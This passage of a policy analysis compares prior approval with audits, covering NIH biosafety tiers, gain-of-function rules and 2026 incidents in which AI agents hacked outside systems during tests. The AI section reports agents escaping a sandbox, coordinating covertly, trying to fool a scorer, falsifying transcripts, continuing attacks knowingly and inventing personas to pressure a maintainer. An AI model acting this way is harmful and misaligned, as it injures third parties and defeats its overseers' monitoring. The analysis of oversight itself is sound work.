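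Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay does little if a factory can add a bribe and nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do little if auditors still win business by being known as lenient.

A university that audits its own researchers has a weaker conflict of interest than a Gujarati auditor, because the researchers don't choose or pay the auditor. But the university may lose grants and reputation if the audit finds something serious. The 2011 HHS plan left audits to each institution, and the compliance officers at the Department of Veterans Affairs worked for the hospitals they checked. In either case, an outside body could re-examine a random fifth of the files for much less than it would cost to audit every institution itself.

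The Gujarat experiment is also a reason for caution about the Institute for Progress's plan to make review boards compete for researchers, who could avoid strict boards as well as slow ones. There are similar doubts about who pays the auditors of AI companies.

### Random inspections and injuries at work

The most direct evidence that inspections can prevent physical harm comes from California, where the workplace safety agency picks some employers for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for random inspection but were not picked.

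Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or drove firms out of business, but with only 409 pairs they could have missed a small effect on jobs. Employers who fear inspectors might also discourage workers from reporting injuries. However, badly hurt workers have a strong reason to claim compensation anyway, so concealment probably doesn't explain the whole drop in costs.

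The lottery matters because inspectors normally go where they expect problems. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), on inspections by the federal workplace safety agency, warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment. A factory inspected because it had an unusually bad year will often do better the next year, even if the inspection has no effect.

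Olken varied how likely officials thought an audit was, whereas Levine and colleagues measured the effect of an inspector's visit. Both groups of Californian employers had been eligible for the same lottery, so they had faced much the same threat of inspection beforehand. The 9% therefore includes any effect of fearing a second visit, but excludes any extra care that uninspected employers took because the lottery might select them.

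That limits how far the result applies to research. If an inspector makes a factory put a guard on a saw, the guard protects workers for years. Many studies end within months, and an auditor who arrives after the last subject has left can no longer protect anyone in that study. To reduce injuries the way the Californian inspectors did, auditors would have to visit while subjects were still enrolled, preferably early on.

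### Auditors who can judge research

Auditors can measure gravel or smoke more easily than they can decide whether a study belongs in a lighter review category. Gujarat could pay auditors by their accuracy because two engineers who test the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, but review boards often disagree about the risk of the same protocol. If an overseer paid research auditors for agreeing with a second auditor about whether a study was minimal risk, they would learn to guess the second auditor's answer. Repeat checks would work better on facts, such as the subjects' ages or the doses they received.

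Qualified auditors would also be scarce. Barnett and colleagues want auditors who are experienced researchers with no conflict of interest. In a small field, the people who understand a method well enough to audit it are often the researcher's collaborators or rivals. Assigning auditors at random helps only if there are enough suitable people. An auditor from another field could check signatures and dates but might miss a dangerous dose.

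One advantage of judging finished work is that auditors might agree with each other more than review boards do, since they can look at what a researcher did. Barnett and colleagues cite a study of grant applications in which reviewers agreed more closely when they mainly judged a person's past performance than when they judged a new proposal. That study concerned scientific merit, though, rather than acceptable risk.

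None of the four field experiments compared audits with prior approval. In Indonesia, a forum of villages had already ranked the projects for funding, and a village meeting had to accept the accounts before officials received each further instalment. Gujarat's factories operated under environmental permits. Danish taxpayers don't need permission to file a return, and most Californian employers can start work without asking a safety inspector, so those two experiments come closest to testing audits alone. They show that auditing can work better than doing nothing, but the Californian inspections prevented only about one in ten of the injuries expected at the workplaces visited.

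## Which genetic and pathogen experiments need approval first

American rules for genetic engineering require approval before some experiments and only notice of others. A laboratory that wants to make a bacterium resistant to an important drug may need federal approval first, while one that wants to make an ordinary genetically modified mouse can start on the day it files a form. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets the rules, which bind every institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research, even on projects with other funding.

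The rules cover recombinant DNA and synthetic versions of it. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA into a molecule that a living cell can copy. Each institution has a biosafety committee, which resembles a review board but checks experiments for the risk of infection and escape rather than for consent.

### The six tiers

Section III of NIH's April 2024 guidelines sorts experiments into six tiers, four of which require approval before the work starts.

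| Tier | What the laboratory needs before it starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Approval from the NIH director and the local committee | Giving a bacterium resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| III-B | Approval from NIH staff and the local committee | Cloning the gene for a very potent poison such as botulinum toxin |
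| III-C | Approval from the local committee and every other responsible authority | Giving volunteers an experimental gene therapy |
| III-D | Approval from the local committee | Inserting a new gene into a dengue virus |
| III-E | No approval, but a notice filed as the work starts | Making a genetically modified mouse that needs only basic containment |
| III-F | Nothing under these rules | Buying a genetically modified mouse |

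For a III-A experiment, NIH must publish the proposal in the Federal Register, allow at least 15 days for comments and set the containment conditions itself. NIH doesn't have to publish III-B proposals, but its staff still set the conditions after consulting experts.

In tier III-E, the researcher signs the same form that III-D requires, which lists the source of the DNA, the organism that will receive it and the planned containment. The local committee reviews every form after the work has started, unlike under the 2011 HHS plan, where no one would have read most of them. The committee should then find any mistake that shows on the form. Researchers doing exempt work don't file a form.

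### What puts an experiment in a tier

The first consideration is the agent, meaning the microbe or toxin involved. NIH places microbes in four risk groups. Group 1 microbes are not associated with disease in healthy adults, while group 4 microbes are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that usually has no treatment or vaccine. Adding DNA to a microbe in groups 2 to 4 generally requires the committee's approval.

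Whether an experiment needs approval also depends on the organism that receives the DNA. Making a modified mouse at the lowest containment level requires only a notice, but making a modified frog or fruit fly at the same level generally requires approval. A fruit fly is hardly more dangerous than a mouse, so the difference probably reflects how much experience laboratories have with modified mice.

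Containment runs from biosafety level 1, an ordinary laboratory with standard precautions, to level 4, the strictest. All notice-only work on microbes and cells must be suitable for level 1. An organism's own biology can also contain it. A researcher may grow up to two-thirds of a virus's genome in cells on notice alone, because the fragment is defective and can't spread by itself. If the cells also contain a "helper" virus that supplies the missing functions, the fragment may be able to spread, and the experiment moves up to III-D.

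The volume of a culture can by itself change the level of review. Growing a harmless modified bacterium in a flask may require only a notice, but growing it in a culture of more than ten litres requires the committee's approval unless the work is exempt.

These criteria leave room for disagreement. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and the investigator makes the first assessment. If a new organism combines DNA from several sources, NIH advises starting the assessment with the most dangerous source and assuming that every piece will work as it did in its original organism.

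### Filing in the wrong tier

If a laboratory inserts a gene into a dengue virus and files the work as III-E, the committee should notice the mistake because the form names the virus. By then, though, the researchers may already have handled the modified virus without proper containment. If a laboratory correctly files work with a virus fragment but fails to notice a helper virus in its cells, the form won't show the error, and someone would have to test the cells to find it.

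Anyone may report a violation. The institution, usually through its committee, must act on the report and send NIH a full account. NIH can then suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research at the institution, or require NIH approval before any such project begins there. The approval requirement resembles the penalty Klitzman and Appelbaum proposed for researchers who misuse self-classification, except that it can cover a whole institution.

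Universities try to prevent mistakes by making it easy to be cautious. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of their category to register the experiment. An unnecessary registration means some paperwork and perhaps a short wait.

### How the rules loosened

NIH issued the first guidelines in 1976, after leading researchers in the field called for a pause on some experiments. They banned several kinds of work and required strict containment for much that laboratories now do routinely. NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as tests and experience suggested that the weakened bacteria used in most experiments survived poorly outside the laboratory.

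The guidelines that NIH (1994) published in the Federal Register already included the notice tier. The top tier's requirements have also loosened. NIH (1998) required a national advisory committee to review those experiments, in addition to approval from the director and the local committee. The 2024 version drops the advisory committee's review. NIH proposed in 2018 to end that committee's review of gene therapy trials, and when it adopted the final changes in 2019, it said it wanted to remove reporting that other regulators already required. NIH therefore loosened some of the rules to remove duplication rather than because of new evidence of safety.

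The current guidelines also let NIH staff approve an experiment under III-B if they decide it is equivalent to a III-A experiment the director has already approved. This doesn't require another round of public comment, but it is allowed only if there are no substantive differences between the experiments and no new information has changed the safety considerations.

New techniques can also lead to stricter rules. NIH (2024) added requirements for gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. Organisms with a gene drive now need at least level 2 containment, and an institution that works with them must appoint a biosafety officer. A few escaped mosquitoes with a gene drive could alter a whole population, even if they never made anyone ill.

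An agent's ability to spread largely explains where NIH accepts notice instead of requiring approval. If a laboratory misfiles work with a harmless bacterium, the likely damage is small and the committee can still stop the experiment, but once an infected technician has carried a contagious virus home, stopping the experiment won't stop the outbreak. However, the tiers reflect what regulators have been willing to accept, not a comparison of accident rates under notice and under approval. Notice-only laboratories also already have a biosafety committee and standard precautions, so their record would be weak evidence about a regime without either.

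### A draft that would end "file and start"

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, sets out a draft policy that would cover naturally occurring pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms. Research covered by the policy could not begin until the committee or its delegate had approved it. Comments are open until 19 October.

For low-risk work, the committee could delegate the decision to one member or a small group, which the current rules forbid. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), this includes work with modified microbes from risk group 1 and with modified organisms at the lowest containment level. Researchers can now start much of this work as soon as they file a notice. They would instead have to wait for approval, though probably not for long. Modified plants, some of which now need approval, would no longer be covered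 by the policy.

The draft would require a quick review beforehand even for familiar work, apparently because such a review takes little effort. It would also strengthen checks afterwards. Committees would periodically review approved projects, and institutions would have to report to NIH any serious incident or failure to obtain approval, within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of it. Institutions would also post incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH.

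A new national centre would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near-misses. NIH promises not to use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. The reports could reveal weak procedures before anybody gets hurt and might eventually provide some of the accident data that the present tiers lack.

ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH in March to distinguish clearly between what it requires and what it leaves to local oversight. A clear distinction matters more once a single delegate can approve an experiment, because a delegate who is unsure what NIH requires will tend to send everything to the full committee.

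### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Separate federal rules govern gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and such changes often occur naturally. The controversy concerns the small part of this research that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment.

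The U.S. government's 2024 policy divided risky work into two categories and required review of both before the work began. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*, an experiment fell into the first category if it used an agent on one list and was reasonably likely to produce an outcome on another. Researchers had to declare such work in their funding proposals, and the funding agency decided whether it belonged in the category. The second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and required a higher level of federal review.

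The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Just before then, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which led to the policy's replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order also called for funding agreements to include penalties. A recipient could immediately lose its current federal funding for a violation and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and the government could attribute a researcher's violation to the employer.

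NIH then withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy, and by 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had already prepared procedures for the old policy. Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than 14 months later.

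The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade a vaccine, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Work that merely could produce such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous research, and agencies may fund it after a review. The policy also bans funding for life-science research that involves countries or entities of concern.

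The ban overlaps with Section III-A, the top tier of the NIH guidelines. Making a pathogen resistant to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes the ban covers, so an experiment that the NIH director could approve under III-A may now be ineligible for federal money.

### Checks before, during and after the work

Most of the 2026 policy applies before an experiment begins. The lead researcher must state in writing whether the proposal involves dangerous or potentially dangerous work. The institution must confirm the answer, and the funding agency reviews it again. If potentially dangerous work is being considered for funding, the researcher and an institutional committee write a full assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

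During the work, the researcher must keep checking whether it has become more dangerous than expected. If the work may meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The institutional committee checks at least once a year that funded projects are following their plans.

The national body may also randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, which are statements that a proposal involves no such work. HHS suggested a similar check for surveys and interviews in 2011, then dropped it. Here the audit would add to three earlier checks on the same statement. The policy does not specify whether auditors would visit laboratories or only read the paperwork, which is all that most of the audits HHS planned would have involved.

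None of this is fully running yet. The review body is due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' instructions by 17 November. Until both exist, projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The policy caps the audit rate at 25% but sets no minimum. A researcher might falsely answer "no" to avoid the 90-day review. If an auditor detects four violations in five, as in the earlier example, a 25% audit rate gives this researcher a 20% chance of being caught. The expected loss from a five-year ban is then 52 weeks, about four times the 13 weeks saved. At a 5% audit rate, the expected loss is only about ten weeks, which is less than the time saved. The audit rate has to exceed roughly 6% for the ban alone to deter this researcher.

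Someone whose experiment is banned outright has more to gain from breaking the rules, perhaps three years of funded work, so by this arithmetic a 25% audit rate would not be enough to deter them. Other penalties add to the deterrent. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain federal money through false statements.

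The policy also sets a penalty of up to five years' ineligibility for failing to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody anticipated. This gives researchers a reason to look carefully. But a researcher who realises in June that a March experiment produced such a result would have to admit having missed it, and may decide to say nothing. The confidential near-miss reports in NIH's biosafety draft would avoid that problem, but some careless laboratories would go unpunished.

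### Objections from both sides

People who want tighter control have long complained that lists lag behind the science. Under the first category of the 2024 policy, a newly discovered virus could escape the rule because it was not yet on the list of agents. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain work because no set of lists can cover everything biologists might do. The new policy applies to any biological agent, though it still relies on a list of outcomes.

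Dropping the list of agents makes classification harder to check. An auditor can easily establish which virus is in a freezer, but would find it much harder to judge whether an experiment had a "substantial risk" of making that virus more transmissible, which would rule out federal funding, or only the potential to do so, which would send it for review. The policy defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, but experts could easily disagree about that, as review boards do about minimal risk.

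Other critics think the policy blocks too much. Infectious disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Researchers may have to create some of the mutations that would let a virus evade a vaccine in order to identify them. The policy's prohibition exempts the development of essential vaccines and treatments, but a basic study of a virus may come years before anyone knows whether it will lead to a vaccine.

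The ban also applies only where federal money is involved. The government encourages institutions that receive none to adopt equivalent procedures, but says that stopping their dangerous work would take new legislation. The ban doesn't cover most purely computational studies, such as designing a virus on a computer without making it.

In federally funded research, the researchers who want to do an experiment still make the first judgement about whether it needs approval. Their institution appoints the committee that helps them assess it. Committee members must not have a conflict of interest in the research they review. The policy encourages institutions to include people from the local community but doesn't require it, whereas a review board for research on people must have an outside member. The funding agency can correct a wrong judgement only if the proposal contains enough detail to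 reveal the error.

The 2026 policy also gives researchers a strong reason to answer no when they are unsure whether it covers a pathogen experiment. If they declare the experiment, they face a risk assessment, a review of about three months and possibly the loss of the project. Researchers who follow Oregon's advice to register a DNA experiment when in doubt lose little if the registration proves unnecessary.

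## AI experiments in 2026 whose harm was found afterwards

In 2026 four frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The models were working as agents, using tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks by themselves. As far as the published accounts show, nobody outside the companies had to approve the tests. These cases are therefore closer than the medical audits to checking afterwards without prior approval. But nobody planned them as an audit scheme with a register and a sample, and most of the checking began only after one company announced a break-in.

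The detection lag for each of the four cases in the table ends on the day the developer learned what its model had done. The last two columns are measured from that day.

| Systems entered | When | How the developer found out | Detection lag | Delay in telling the victim | Delay in telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Internal alarm, then a match with the victim's records | 9 days | None | 1 day |
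| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Search of old logs | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Search of old logs | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Testing vendor | About 8–13 weeks | Unclear | About 7 weeks |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox, a sealed test environment, to keep them off the internet. The models got out through a flaw in a supporting service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its report on the incident that they went from their first foothold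 there to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm about odd activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the test. They found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The victim's records let OpenAI connect the test to the intrusion, much as employers' reports let the Danish tax office check a return.

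OpenAI had evidence that its agents were misbehaving well before the nine days in the table. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service supporting the tests had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

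Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the crash.

OpenAI has since restricted network access and shut down the research model. Automated monitors now read agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to alert staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have called in its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed the claim.

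### What METR learned from the logs

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining the attack. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. These records show that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

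OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the test answers online, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

METR also found that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put a lot of work into finding ways to alter them. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the two statements may concern different records. In an AI experiment, either the researcher or the model under test may alter the log, so it has to be stored where the model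 can't write to it.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that, while drafting and editing the report, it kept in mind that its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

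There was also too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. Their first set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller one after they pointed this out. A full investigation would also examine which parts of a model's training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that this could take weeks or months.

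### One faulty test set-up and four companies

Anthropic began searching its own logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs (each run is one attempt by a model at a test), and in six of them a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

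In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could contact two of the three organisations at first. Neither had noticed anything, and without the logs they might never have found out.

Irregular, a security start-up, supplied the environment for the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company knew until Anthropic searched its logs. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and that Irregular informed the affected developers late that month. Anthropic's search therefore probably helped to expose break-ins by other companies' models.

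Irregular says that breaches disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all came from this one issue. These OpenAI breaches appear to be separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the confirmation followed an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Google had known for about seven weeks by then, so more frequent audits would not have shortened the delay, though a legal deadline for reporting might have.

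Constantin sees the episode more as a failure to manage a supplier than as four companies losing control of four models. That describes the cause well, but the models did not all behave alike once they were online. In all four runs that made up the most serious incident, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued the attack. A newer research model broke in but stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

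The six bad runs were about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had audited a random 5% of the runs, about 7,000 transcripts, it would have had roughly a 26% chance of opening at least one of the six. It reviewed every run instead, which is more practical with computer logs than with hospital charts. Even a full search may miss something. Anthropic later told investors in its stock-market listing documents that four models had entered outside systems, one more than it had reported in July. Newsbomb's *Anthropic* adds that these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active running, and that the company suspended some tests and riskier training environments while it improved its safeguards.

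### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, not to carry out a cybersecurity exercise. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. On 18 June the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

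OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to an address for tips from the public. Services Australia saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The prime minister made the breach public on 24 September.

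Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said he now thought it better to inform people early, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. Services Australia didn't know about the weakness while OpenAI was gathering facts, so it could not repair it.

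A scheme that uses registration notices to decide which experiments to audit could easily miss a case like this. A notice that described research into medical spending would probably have put the run in the lowest risk category, so a risk-weighted audit would rarely have picked it. The danger came from giving an agent internet access without the usual safeguards, which could not be inferred from the topic. A useful notice would have to state what the agent could reach and which safeguards were off.

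OpenAI now says it will notify those affected immediately. It is also searching its tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By early October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

### Cases that surfaced in the autumn

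In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The total is a poor measure of harm, because some of the incidents since made public did no damage. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The model's task was to make up example tasks on random web pages and perform them, so this was another experiment that would have looked harmless on an approval form. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

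Outside investigators found some cases that the developers had not announced. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on 28 September that agents had tried, apparently without success, to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. Four months after the first attempt, Transluce still could not confidently say whose agents they were, although the activity resembled what it had seen from OpenAI's. Outsiders can see an agent's visits to a website, but they would need the developer's log to find out what its task was.

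On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. Inc. Russia reports that the lawsuit lists at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public, including some that involved access to employees' personal data. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all large developers face the same risks. Lawsuits like this one could discourage other developers from searching their logs unless the law requires it, because a developer that never searches has far fewer incidents to admit.

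### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access, so no model had to escape from anything. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

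In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on someone's vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, an alarm flagged unusual data leaving AISI's systems. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within about an hour. Detection therefore took three days at most. AISI was partly lucky that its general network security reacted to this kind of traffic, because nobody was watching the test itself. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run, and says that staff will have to justify internet access each time.

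The alarm did better than a small random audit would have. Suppose that AISI had waited for the runs to finish and then examined six of them, about 5%, chosen by lot. The chance that all six would come from the 112 clean runs is

(112/122) × (111/121) × (110/120) × (109/119) × (108/118) × (107/117) ≈ 0.59

So the audit would have missed all ten bad runs about 59% of the time. Finding one would probably have made AISI search the rest, but AISI would have had to examine 31 runs, a quarter of the total, for a 95% chance of finding one. Auditing only the riskiest model, Mythos 5, would have improved the odds. Nine of its 43 runs were bad, and six audits drawn from those 43 would have missed all nine about 22% of the time. However, AISI would have had to suspect that model beforehand.

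AISI found that 8% of its runs were bad, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and most of Anthropic's runs were in environments that were supposed to be offline. An audit rate that suits one kind of test can therefore be far too low for another.

AISI's bad runs began on 25 July, the day after Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Anthropic published its findings on the 30th, which was fast compared with the other cases. But unless Anthropic had warned AISI privately, an announcement on the 24th might have led AISI to postpone the test or at least watch it more closely.

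### What a check of the set-up might have caught

Anthropic says that it or Irregular could have prevented its incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. The simplest check would have been to try opening an outside website from the test machine. The same fault caused the incidents at four companies, so a few minutes' work at Irregular might have prevented all of them. A reviewer could also have looked up the name of the fictional company that the models were supposed to attack. The name matched a real company's web address, and four of Anthropic's six bad runs ended up at that address.

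Another useful check is whether the task has a solution. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. AISI found a similar fault in its own instructions, which in a number of runs wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Fixing such faults would have reduced the misbehavior but not ended it, because some AISI agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

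The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic describe controls on the test environment but no separate review of the experiments before they began. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, but it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. An approval can go out of date in the same way, so permission for a test would have to lapse when the test is run on a more capable model.

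Prior approval would have been weaker against the escape at OpenAI. The agents used flaws that the software's maker did not know about, and a committee reading the plan in the spring would have been unlikely to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a service for storing software. Prior approval could have helped more with the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken over an internal service, and anyone whose permission it needed to continue would have had the previous two weeks' evidence to consider. OpenAI might still have got permission, since its engineers believed they had fixed the problem.

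### Reading the logs in time

The best reason to check afterwards is that the logs let investigators reconstruct behaviour no reviewer had foreseen and find break-ins that several victims had missed. If the experiments had been approved beforehand but not logged, Services Australia and at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's case would not have known that anyone had been in their systems.

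But the logs did not prevent the first intrusion against any of these victims. By the time OpenAI linked its test to the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents had already entered Hugging Face's systems, copied private data and shared stolen passwords with one another. The Medicare agent had finished its work almost two months before anyone at OpenAI recorded what it had done. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the private data.

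The second reading is more convincing for tests that can reach outside systems, because agents do damage faster than people read logs. The attack on Hugging Face escalated within hours, so even a weekly audit would probably have come too late. AISI's alarm shows that a check during the run can stop an agent early, but only if someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, also reached people who could have stopped the test, but they let it continue.

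## Audits and advance checks for companies that train frontier AI

In those cases, the developers mostly searched their own logs, and they chose what outsiders saw. Several new laws and promises would give outsiders a larger role. The table sorts the main ones by when the check takes place.

| Arrangement | When | Legal force | Who chooses and pays the checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | Before a training run | Company policy | OpenAI uses its own senior staff | A veto on the run |
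| Evaluators inside Anthropic | During the work | Agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; it pays Accenture, while non-profits would fund themselves | Bad publicity |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | During the work | Agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI chooses | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | During and afterwards | Voluntary | The developer chooses | None |
| Illinois audits | Afterwards, yearly from 2028 | State law | The developer chooses and pays | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
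| European Commission evaluations | Mostly after release | EU law | The Commission chooses | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Permission from inside the company

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a planned activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes its usual purpose as showing that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI wants to use it earlier, and wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because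 new levels of capability make it harder to argue rigorously about AI than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

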